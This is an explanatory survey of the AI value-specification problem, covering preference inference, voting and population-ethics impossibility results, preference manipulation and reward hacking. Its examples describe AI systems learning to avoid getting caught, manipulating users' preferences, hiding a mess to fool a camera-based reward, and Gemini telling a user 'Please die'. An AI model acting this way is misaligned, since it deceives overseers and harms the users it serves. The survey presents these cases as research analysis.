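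The correct explanation is probably much longer, because it has to record which of Bea's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and changed it more for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of a person needs figures like these for every bias. It also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the correct explanation is just 20 bits longer than a degenerate one, the rule makes it about a million times less likely.

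They call this last step a conjecture, and support it partly by noting that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple method, which is only weak evidence. But the problem would remain even if the conjecture were false, because if the correct explanation were as short as any other, its exact opposite would be about as short. Someone could also design a programming language in which the correct explanation is one symbol long, but they would have to know that explanation first.

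### What the data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown about the reward, even with unlimited data, if the program did know how people plan. It finds that most kinds of data make the reward only partly identifiable, meaning that no amount of that data would fully determine it.

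| Data | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational behaviour | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
| Behaviour with errors that follow a known formula | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Error-free comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards, and at most everything except their order and which are zero |
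| Comparisons with errors that follow a known formula | Only the rewards for impossible events |

Some of these gaps are harmless. Potential shaping gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. A robot gains 4.5 points for entering the kitchen. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 5 points, which discounts to 4.5 at the time of entry. The gain and loss cancel, so the shaping gives the robot no new reason to enter the kitchen.

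In the model, comparisons with errors are more informative than comparisons without them, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. A helper can therefore infer the size of the gap from the error rate. If Bea picks soup over curry 75% of the time and soup over bread 95% of the time, the gaps are ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and ln 19 ≈ 2.9. With bread at 0, soup is worth 2.9 and curry 1.8. A coin toss between soup and bread is worth about 1.5, so the helper can tell that she would rather have curry. If she never made mistakes, the helper would learn only that she ranks soup above curry above bread, and couldn't tell whether she would prefer curry or the coin toss. Skalse and colleagues warn that this method relies heavily on people's errors following the exact formula.

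If the program only needs the best policy in the environment where it learned the reward, nearly all the data sources studied are good enough, with error-free comparisons the main exception. They may not be enough if the environment changes. Suppose a courier takes a ferry that lands at the north or south pier with equal probability, and her behaviour shows that the crossing is worth 5 points on average. The north pier might be worth 10 and the south 0, or the reverse, or 1,000 and −990. This makes no difference until a new ferry always lands at the north pier, and then the learned reward could be wrong by any amount. Watching people in several environments would reduce the problem, as would further assumptions, such as that a pier is worth the same however she gets there.

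All these results assume the planner is known, but it usually isn't. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. The uncertainty that remains under a correct model is mostly manageable, at least in familiar surroundings, so the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified is the more serious obstacle.

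### Assumptions, speech and caution

Quite weak assumptions rule out the strangest explanations. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, Bea is neither anti-rational nor without preferences. But she could still want everything she does, including her slips and relapses. Economists often assume that people want what they choose, as an approximation, and call this revealed preference. It works badly for someone who eats crisps every night and regrets it every morning. Assuming that her errors are random doesn't help either, because a program would then treat a mistake she repeats every night as strong evidence of what she wants.

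Researchers have therefore tried to model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, or to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions needed to infer values normative, because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation can't supply. They don't think their result makes the problem hopeless. The theorem applies to people too, yet people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. This is good evidence that workable assumptions exist, but nobody has written them down yet.

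A program could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice is playing poker and matches Bob's bet instead of folding. Her bet alone doesn't show whether she wants his money or wants to flatter him by letting him win. If she judged by the cards, she expected to win, so she wants the money. If she judged by Bob's confidence, she expected to lose, so she wants to flatter him. To use this on a real person, a program would have to know which activity in the brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

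When Bea says that she likes soup, her statement is formally one more piece of behaviour, and an anti-rational Bea would say the opposite of what she wanted. Speech still makes inferring her values easier, because we can plausibly assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is imperfect, since people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

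This instability supports Vinding's argument in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (2018) that not even one person's preferences can be put into a machine with any precision. If Bea's answer depends on how someone asks, she may not have a precise preference. But a helper may not need one in that case, because Bea would presumably be content with either meal. Imprecision matters more when the two answers lead to very different outcomes that are hard to reverse.

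The remaining approach is to act well without knowing what people value. Suppose a helper can't tell whether soup is worth 10 to Bea and curry 0, or the reverse. Guessing is worth 5 on average, so a plate with half of each, worth 6 either way, is better. Letting her choose is worth 10 if she picks the meal she prefers, but 0 if she is anti-rational and picks the other one. Deferring to people, as the robot does in the off-switch game, therefore assumes something about how their choices relate to their wants.

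Armstrong and Mindermann show that averaging over possible rewards can also go wrong by favouring actions that change the person. Suppose that leaving Bea alone scores 0.6 by her present wants. Conditioning her to crave one brand of soup scores 0.59 by those wants and 1 by the new craving. If the helper assigns a 5% chance that the craving is what she really wants, conditioning her has an expected score of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.59 ≈ 0.61, so the helper does it. A cautious design would need a separate rule against this, and writing that rule means specifying what counts as manipulation.

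### Does finite training leave everything open?

*AI Alignment Is Impossible* (Lutz, 2026), an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, argues more broadly that neither reasoning alone nor training with rewards and punishments can make an AI care about people. Lutz, a philosopher who works on the foundations of moral reasoning, follows David Hume in holding that reasoning can't get from facts about what is to conclusions about what one ought to do without some prior sympathy. He thinks training fails because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, a problem philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by evidence.

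The mathematics is right. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2*n*, which makes the next number 10. It also fits 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4), which makes it 34, and anyone can make up more such rules. In Lutz's example, trainers punish an AI for paving over a simulated Phoenix to build a solar farm, and it learns a rule that spares simulated cities but not the real Phoenix. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the scale of the problem, and calls alignment "a fool's errand".

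But this argument applies to all learning from experience, and would equally imply that doctors can't learn to recognise measles. As Thorstad objected to Krakovna and Kramar, learners don't treat every rule that fits the examples as equally likely. Most people, for example, expect 10 after 8. Underdetermination means that training examples alone don't guarantee good behaviour in new cases, but good behaviour could still be likely.

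Children are the obvious counterexample, because they learn values from finitely many rewards and punishments. Lutz replies that parenting illustrates the problem, since young children look for loopholes in their instructions, though he grants that moral teaching mostly "clicks" at some point. His account of Hume suggests a better reply, that children, unlike an AI, start with sympathy. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* proposes a biological basis for this sympathy, a hypothesised "compassion / spite circuit" in the brain that makes other people's feelings rewarding or unpleasant.

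This reply makes the argument more plausible but changes its conclusion. The obstacle is now that an AI may start with the wrong tendencies, which designers might be able to change. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes humans' innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for this. Nobody has yet shown that this approach will work or that it is impossible.

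In Lutz's most worrying example, trainers punish an AI for bad behaviour, hoping that it learns "Don't do bad things", but it may learn "Don't get caught" instead. The second rule is simple and natural, so the example doesn't depend on there being infinitely many strange rules. It scores as well as the first rule if the trainers catch every offence, and better if they miss some that raise the AI's score. Trainers could try to distinguish between the rules by making the AI wrongly believe that nobody is watching, but a capable AI might recognise the trick. Unlike the paved-over city, this example gives a reason to expect a particular failure, and that reason applies whether or not learning from finite data works in general.

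### Do language models already know what people want?

Much of this discussion assumed that a machine would start with no knowledge of people. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, in which people explain what they want and judge what others do. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claims that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already close to specifying human values as well as an ordinary person could.

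Barnett is criticizing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. In an old example of Yudkowsky's, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a wish-granting machine throws her out of it. The wish left out nearly everything he cared about. According to Barnett, MIRI thought it would be hard to write an explicit function that captured everything people care about, and GPT-4 is almost such a function. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask how good that outcome is, and the answer will usually be about as sensible as a person's. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer, or that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

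Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict human judgements. He said the difficulty had always been getting the right values into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values makes this harder, however well the system can predict them. Another critic pointed out that a program could also "solve" value specification by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever picked up. Barnett's defenders responded that a language model is available at every step of a decision and can take in far more of the context than a stranger on the phone.

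Soares raised a different objection, that answering ethical questions as well as a person is too low a standard. A powerful system needs a description of value that stays accurate when the system searches hard for the highest-scoring outcome. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in ten thousand. Someone who asks it about a few plans a day will rarely notice, but a system that searches a million plans will find about a hundred that are misjudged, and some of these may score highest. Barnett thinks Soares's standard is unreasonable and stricter than the one implied by MIRI's early essays.

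Barnett seems to be right on the narrower point. A system that usually gives a sensible answer when asked about almost any outcome is real progress on conveying what people want. In Melo and colleagues' design, which pairs a model with a judge, a language model could now do much of the judging, though without any proof that its verdicts are right. A year after his post, Barnett restated his main point in terms of behavior, saying that language models usually do what users mean, whereas the machines in older thought experiments followed flawed goals to the letter.

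Several researchers have since gone further. In March 2026, the publication Transformer quoted the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso as saying that training on human text produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that models inherit many humanlike motivations from this training, a stronger claim than that they understand people. Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude rely on the model's understanding, because Claude must know what "harmless" means to follow a principle that uses the word. These are informed opinions, not measurements, and they support the claim about understanding much better than the claim about motivation.

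Understanding what people value doesn't by itself make anyone act on it. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do. In a 2017 research agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI pointed out that people don't give up contraception when they learn that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction. In a cruder case, Scientific American reported in early 2025 that Google's language model Gemini had told a user, "Please die." Gemini would very probably have called that message cruel if asked, so a lack of moral knowledge is unlikely to explain it.

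Some of Barnett's supporters ask how anyone knows that a model which reliably acts well is only predicting human preferences and doesn't share them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains why this is hard to answer. A model that always helps people may want to help them, or it may want something else and help because that is the best way to get it. Both explanations fit its behaviour, just as all three explanations fit Bea's order. To tell them apart, researchers have to make assumptions about how training shapes motives, or look inside the model, as in the case of Alice.

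## Is there one set of values to specify when people disagree and change?

A machine that serves several people has to combine what they want, and a fair vote may not determine how. Suppose three housemates share a robot that has time for one job each evening.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cook | Clean | Garden |
| Ben | Clean | Garden | Cook |
| Cy | Garden | Cook | Clean |

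Ana and Cy prefer cooking to cleaning, Ana and Ben prefer cleaning to gardening, and Ben and Cy prefer gardening to cooking. Whichever job the robot does, two of the three housemates would prefer the same alternative. Voting in stages hides this problem without solving it, because whoever programs the order of the votes chooses the job. If the housemates vote between cooking and cleaning and then put the winner up against gardening, gardening wins. If they start with cleaning against gardening, cooking wins. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

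### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that switching to another voting procedure doesn't get rid of the difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he asked which procedures could turn people's rankings of some options into a group ranking while meeting five conditions:

1. *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
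2. *Social ordering.* It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. *Weak Pareto.* If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
4. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no one person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank X and Y.

With at least two people and at least three options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting breaks the second. Awarding points for each place breaks the fifth. Suppose a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Three people rank cooking first, cleaning second and gardening third, and two rank cleaning first, gardening second and cooking third, so cleaning beats cooking by 7 points to 6. If those two people then move gardening to the bottom of their lists, cooking beats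 cleaning by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank cooking against cleaning.

The theorem shows that no formula can turn every group's rankings into one list of priorities and meet all five conditions. It doesn't show that every group has a cycle, or that the robot has nothing acceptable to do. The housemates could have the robot cook, clean and garden on successive evenings.

Arrow's procedures also use only rankings. He left out the strength of people's preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If a machine can compare utility between people, his theorem no longer applies. Suppose the housemates score each job from 0 to 10, keeping the same rankings.

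| | Cook | Clean | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cy | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 21 | 12 |

Cleaning now wins easily. But Cy slightly prefers cooking to cleaning, and if he exaggerates by giving cooking 10 and cleaning 0, cooking wins by 20 to 19. Ben's 10 also may not reflect as strong a preference as Ana's. The robot could estimate the strength of preferences from how often people make mistakes, as in Skalse and colleagues' model, but then a careful person would seem to care more than a careless one.

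Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that these two obstacles, comparing people and keeping them honest, may not apply to AI systems. That seems optimistic for any system whose users know it is learning from them. But rough comparisons between people are often good enough. Most people would agree that a housemate with a broken wrist needs a cooked meal more than another needs a tidy flower bed.

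### When one person's judgements form a cycle

Eckersley is more worried about theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, because here the conflict can arise within a single person's moral judgements. In one theorem, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius shows that four plausible conditions are inconsistent. The numbers below stand for welfare, where anything above 0 is a life worth living, and 10,000 people is taken to be a large enough group for the third condition to apply.

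| Judgement | Condition behind it |
|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 are at least as good as 10,010 people at 3 | Some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living |
| 10,010 people at 3 are better than 10,010 people at 2 | Of two equal populations of the same size, the happier is better |
| 10,010 people at 2 are at least as good as 10 people at 110 together with 10,000 at 1 | Equality at a low level can make up for the loss to a happy few, if enough others gain |
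| 10 people at 110 together with 10,000 at 1 are at least as good as 10 people at 100 | Making existing people happier and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse |

Together, the four judgements imply that the first population is better than itself. No utility function can satisfy all four, because that population's utility would have to be greater than itself.

Few machines choose between whole populations, but Eckersley points out that a system that allocates doctors' time and money already trades off lifespan, quality of life and fertility. Learning values from people wouldn't help, because supervisors who accept all four conditions would give the machine inconsistent answers. Weighting total welfare against average welfare doesn't work well either, since weights that seem sensible for today's population could make the average nearly irrelevant in a much larger one.

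Many philosophers respond by giving up one of the conditions. For example, some accept that a huge population of lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. He proposes giving machines uncertain objectives instead. A machine could treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, or assign, say, a 70% probability to one outcome being better than another.

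He proves that the machine must be unsure about at least two of the judgements in the cycle. If it doubts only the first row of the table and accepts the other three, it follows that 10,010 people at 3 are better than 10 people at 100, so the machine has to reject the first judgement rather than just doubt it. The probabilities it assigns to each of the four judgements being wrong must add up to at least 100%, since every consistent ranking breaks at least one of them.

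An uncertain machine still has to act. Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better action, and considers none of them ideal. Repeated choices can also add up to a loss. Suppose a planning system can't rank a clinic against a school. It replaces a planned 20-bed clinic with a school, and later replaces the school with an 18-bed clinic. Neither swap looks like a mistake, but together they lose two beds. The system can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse than that. The proposal therefore seems workable, and it stops a machine from acting confidently on a contested theory, but it leaves the hard cases to people, who don't know the answers either.

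### A fair process instead of the right values

The housemates may never agree on which job is best, but they might agree to take turns. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply a similar idea to AI in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). They argue that telling a system to follow people's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when it works in many settings and affects many parties, and that these standards have the wrong kind of justification. They would instead align AI with principles that result from fair processes, because people with different values could accept principles justified publicly in this way.

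Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but answers that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. People do disagree about fairness. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness in automated decisions. On this view, if Ana breaks her wrist and can't cook, taking strict turns is no longer fair, but a lottery that gives her half the evenings might be. The housemates would then have to agree on how strong her claim is.

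Großmann is right that the problem moves, but the new problem may be easier to solve, because people who disagree about results often accept the same procedure, as candidates do when they concede an election. The more immediate difficulty is that developers don't yet have such a procedure. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions for AI. They conclude that when reasonable people disagree morally, none of these methods provides enough reason to think a system's answers are correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose them.

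Großmann also claims more broadly that alignment is not well defined. He separates three questions: what the target should be; what people actually want and what actions will lead to; and how the target changes over time. He warns against calling every bad outcome misalignment. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, and transformers later caused severe harm. The invention would have seemed aligned with people's intentions at the time, but someone who judged by consequences would later call the system misaligned. Großmann thinks people should fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time.

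This shows that "aligned" means little until someone specifies what the system is aligned with. A narrow task can still have a definite target, such as a list of approved actions. Großmann's argument works well against claims that a system is aligned with human values in general.

### Machines that change what people want

A fair process could settle on a target that the machine itself then alters. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study an assistant that can change the preferences by which people judge it. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one he sees at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the assistant stops showing them, he returns to his original views. Over ten exchanges, the totals are:

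| | Scored by Bob as he is at the time | Scored by Bob as he was at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Show a conspiracy theory every time | +800 | −1,000 |
| Show none | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises the scores Bob gives at the time of each exchange will convert him whenever it has more than two exchanges to plan for. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when they click.

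Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this but creates what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a believer when the assistant learns his preferences, the assistant will keep him one. Similarly, if a therapy chatbot learned its user's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it might keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

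They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and all had flaws. Some led the assistant to influence people in undesirable ways, while others were so cautious that in many settings the assistant could do nothing. Giving the assistant a short planning horizon helps in Bob's case, because converting him brings no net gain within two exchanges, but it can create other incentives to influence people.

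The scores don't show whether a change in someone's preferences is for the better. If the example involved not conspiracy theories but piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, the scores could be exactly the same, but many people would approve of the influence. A designer therefore needs some other basis for judging which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count, and AI assistants might be able to do the same.

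### Can an encoding of values keep up?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no encoding of human values can be complete, whether it is a reward function, a set of written principles or a model learned from people's preferences. The argument combines three problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, so no utility function can represent them all.
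- An AI system changes the world for which its designers encoded the values. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem.

Spizzirri uses consent to illustrate the third problem. Designers might train an assistant to get users' explicit approval before taking important actions. Users then grow attached to the assistant and approve actions they would once have refused. The assistant still follows the rule, but approval no longer shows what the designers intended.

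According to Spizzirri, each problem blocks the solutions to the others. For example, designers could handle conflicting values by weighting them, but they can't work out what the weights should be from data about behaviour. Even if the machine keeps a list of options that no other option clearly beats, it must eventually pick one, which means favouring some values over others. But people have to do this too. A judge who weighs mercy against justice has to give something up, and we don't conclude that she has no values or can't be trusted. The argument shows that, if Berlin is right, no encoding of human values can be both complete and consistent, but a machine may be able to act well without one.

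Designers could keep updating the encoding. Spizzirri argues that this produces only a "moving trap", because each new version is also incomplete and the system's own effects will make it outdated. That follows if the aim is completeness, but if the aim is to keep errors small, success depends on how fast they appear and how fast people correct them. Suppose an encoding goes wrong in a further 1% of cases each month. After five years without updates, it is wrong in 60% of cases, whereas a full correction every month keeps the error rate from exceeding about 1%.

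Updates work less well when people can't see the errors. If reviewers recognise only half of them, the rest build up to 30% after five years. In a plausible example from Spizzirri, reviewers reward a system for explaining itself clearly but can't tell whether its explanations describe how it really reached its answers, so further ratings don't correct inaccurate explanations. Updates also fail if the system changes the reviewers' standards, as the assistant changes Bob's, or if it does irreversible harm before the next correction. They work only if the system is corrigible enough to accept them.

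The argument therefore applies only partly to systems that update. Spizzirri accepts that specifying processes and constraints partially and repeatedly may work in practice. Spizzirri recommends letting a system's values develop through interaction, but concedes that checking whether such values are genuine would be at least as hard as checking specified ones.

### The cost of agreeing on many values

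Even a complete list of values might be too long for people and machines to agree on. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) models alignment as a conversation among *N* participants, some human and some AI, about *M* objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The participants start with different beliefs about which situation they are in and revise them as they exchange messages. They agree when, with high probability, every two participants' expected scores differ by at most ε on every objective.

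Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. The bound holds even if the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on small sets of values instead.

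The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that the bound becomes astronomical only if the number of objectives or participants does, for instance if every possible situation needs its own objective. For a thousand participants, a thousand objectives and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives about 6.6 billion bits, ignoring an unknown constant factor. That is about 830 megabytes, smaller than many film files.

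The communication required could still be far greater than this minimum. The number of messages Nayebi proves sufficient includes a term *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. In the same example, with δ at 0.01, this term comes to about 10<sup>38</sup> messages. Nayebi describes the two bounds as closely matched, apart from terms that grow only polynomially, but here those terms are the difference between a film download and something no computer could do. The results therefore don't establish how many values people could feasibly specify.

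Nayebi also gives a figure for participants with limited computing power. Using one particular method, two participants with one objective and very loose standards could need a number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long. A better method might need far fewer steps.

The model also leaves out differences in what people want, which cause the housemates' trouble. Everyone in the model scores a given situation the same way and differs only in what they know and believe about the world. Ana, Ben and Cy could know all the same facts and still want different jobs done. Exchanging information wouldn't change that, so agreeing on values may be harder than these bounds suggest.

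Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is inevitable when there are very many possible situations. The proof concerns participants who learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. The smaller the difference between their beliefs, the more samples they need to detect it. The proof uses a difference as small as e<sup>−*D*</sup>, where *D* is the number of possible situations. With only 100 situations, detecting it would take about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> samples.

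This doesn't quite establish that reward hacking is inevitable. If there were only 100 situations, a tester could check the system's behaviour in each one. When there are too many to list, sampling will miss dangerous rare cases, as Nayebi says, but the system might still behave well in them, depending partly on how hard it searches for high scores. Nayebi's practical advice is to concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes would do the most damage, instead of trying to cover every situation evenly. This advice doesn't depend on reward hacking being inevitable.

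*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* claims that no system trained on human feedback can closely represent diverse values, be feasible to train, and stay robust to attacks and new conditions all at once. As with Nayebi's bounds, designers can respond by requiring less of the system.

### Smaller targets

One way to specify less is to give each system only the objectives its job requires. A coding assistant needs to write working code, which mostly doesn't require moral philosophy. Eckersley replies that small decisions can also violate principles people care about, and that a long series of them can have serious consequences. For example, a delivery robot with no fairness objective may still send all the noisy traffic down the poorest street. Its designers don't need a theory of justice to prevent this, but someone has to notice the problem and add a rule.

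Nayebi proposes corrigibility as a small set of values that people could share whatever else they believe, and offers the five-utility agent as an example. This avoids much of the disagreement, because people who want very different things from a machine can all want to be able to stop it. Shutdown also avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies only when there are at least three options. With only "on" and "off", majority voting can't produce a cycle and meets all of Arrow's conditions.

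The advantage disappears when people have to choose how to correct the system, because there are usually many possible changes and the people in charge can end up in the same kind of cycle as the housemates. Corrigibility also doesn't settle who should be in charge. If Ana tells the robot to stop and Ben tells it to carry on, it needs a rule about whose command counts. Letting anyone stop it is sensible for a kitchen robot, but not for a surgical robot in the middle of an operation.

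Corrigibility itself also requires some judgements about values. Someone has to choose the other goals that Nayebi's agent must preserve. Under the 2015 conditions, a corrigible assistant must not manipulate people, so it must be able to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. It can't do this just by looking at how people's preferences change, as the example of Bob and the piano lessons shows. Designers would have to decide which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable. People disagree about that too, but probably less than they disagree about how to live, and the law already has workable rules about fraud and undue influence.

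## Can an imperfect reward be optimised safely?

Even when people agree on what they want, they usually have to train a system on a proxy that is easier to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is completely safe. They call a proxy reward hackable if switching between some pair of policies would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. If no such pair exists, optimisation cannot improve the proxy at the expense of what people want.

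Suppose a robot's owner wants a clean kitchen but rewards the robot for how tidy the room looks on camera.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 5 | 5 |
| Clean the kitchen and air it | 6 | 5 |
| Hide the mess in a cupboard | 1 | 7 |

If the robot couldn't hide the mess, the proxy would not be hackable. The camera would still miss the fresh air, but the proxy would never rank a worse policy above a better one. The option to hide the mess makes the proxy hackable, because switching from cleaning to hiding raises the proxy reward from 5 to 7 and lowers the true reward from 5 to 1.

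Safe simplifications are hard to identify by inspection. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, but a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

Randomness makes safe proxies much rarer. Suppose the kitchen robot can't hide the mess but can toss a weighted coin to decide what to do. If it cleans and airs the kitchen 90% of the time and does nothing otherwise, it averages 5.4 points of true reward and 4.5 of proxy reward. Switching to plain cleaning raises the proxy reward to 5 but lowers the true reward to 5, so the proxy is now hackable.

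Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward. They prove that when an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when the agent is limited to policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or to policies that are almost deterministic.

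A more hopeful theorem covers finite sets of policies. If the policies don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still ranks some policies above others. A neural network stored at finite precision can represent only finitely many policies, so strictly speaking the theorem applies to it. But the proof changes the true reward gradually until two policies tie, and with so many policies, a very small change may be enough to produce a tie. The guaranteed proxy could then be nearly as hard to specify as the true reward.

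A proxy reward is "hackable" if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, though training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues point out that the definition even counts a robot that could have solved climate change but learned to wash dishes instead. Großmann cites their theorem in arguing that alignment is not solvable. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that every improvement in the proxy is safe, but it doesn't show how likely or how harmful the unsafe ones are. Nayebi's bound on reward hacking has the same limitation.

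### Features the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when designers reward some of the things they care about and omit others. Their recommender system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four scores. People's attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If the system starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, it could develop like this:

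| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, because the system began with too little revenue and engagement, but then falls below its starting point while the proxy keeps improving. Designers who checked the results only midway would conclude that the proxy worked.

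The loss here is modest because no score falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimising a proxy pushes utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, pushing any feature far enough, up or down, must make the world either impossible or very bad overall, which is typical when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the one before. Second, an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. How serious an omission is therefore depends on how bad the omitted feature can get. A recommender that neglects one kind of content can only reduce it to zero, but a system that neglects human safety can do much more harm.

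The theorem assumes that the proxy ignores a feature entirely. A reward learned from people's ratings of whole answers probably reflects most features a little but gives some the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small error of this kind can do great damage when the reward treats a useful step as valuable in itself. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, and each round trip takes 1,000 steps. Its designers add 1 point for every step it spends at the loading dock, because loading is useful. Delivering earns about 0.1 points per step and standing at the dock earns 1, so a robot that maximises its average reward never leaves the dock.

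One remedy is to make the system leave unchanged every feature that the proxy omits, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult when designers can't list those features.

The other remedy is to update the reward during use. In the recommender example, the designers could reward revenue and engagement until all four scores reach 5, then stop the system at the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding whichever features currently matter most guarantees an improvement if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world much between updates. Combining the two remedies can bring the system to the best possible state.

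Correcting a reward, like updating an encoding of values, requires the designers to see the errors and the system to accept the correction. The errors are hard to see if the designers omitted well-being because they couldn't measure it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to business contracts, which people sometimes leave incomplete, expecting a court with better information to fill the gaps. A court can do this because the parties can't easily disable it.

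### Penalties for straying, and errors with heavy tails

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models more helpful. They train a second model to predict people's ratings of responses, then adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. They usually subtract a penalty from the score for straying from the original model, because the predicted ratings are most reliable for responses like the ones people rated. The standard penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become and averages it over the new model's responses.

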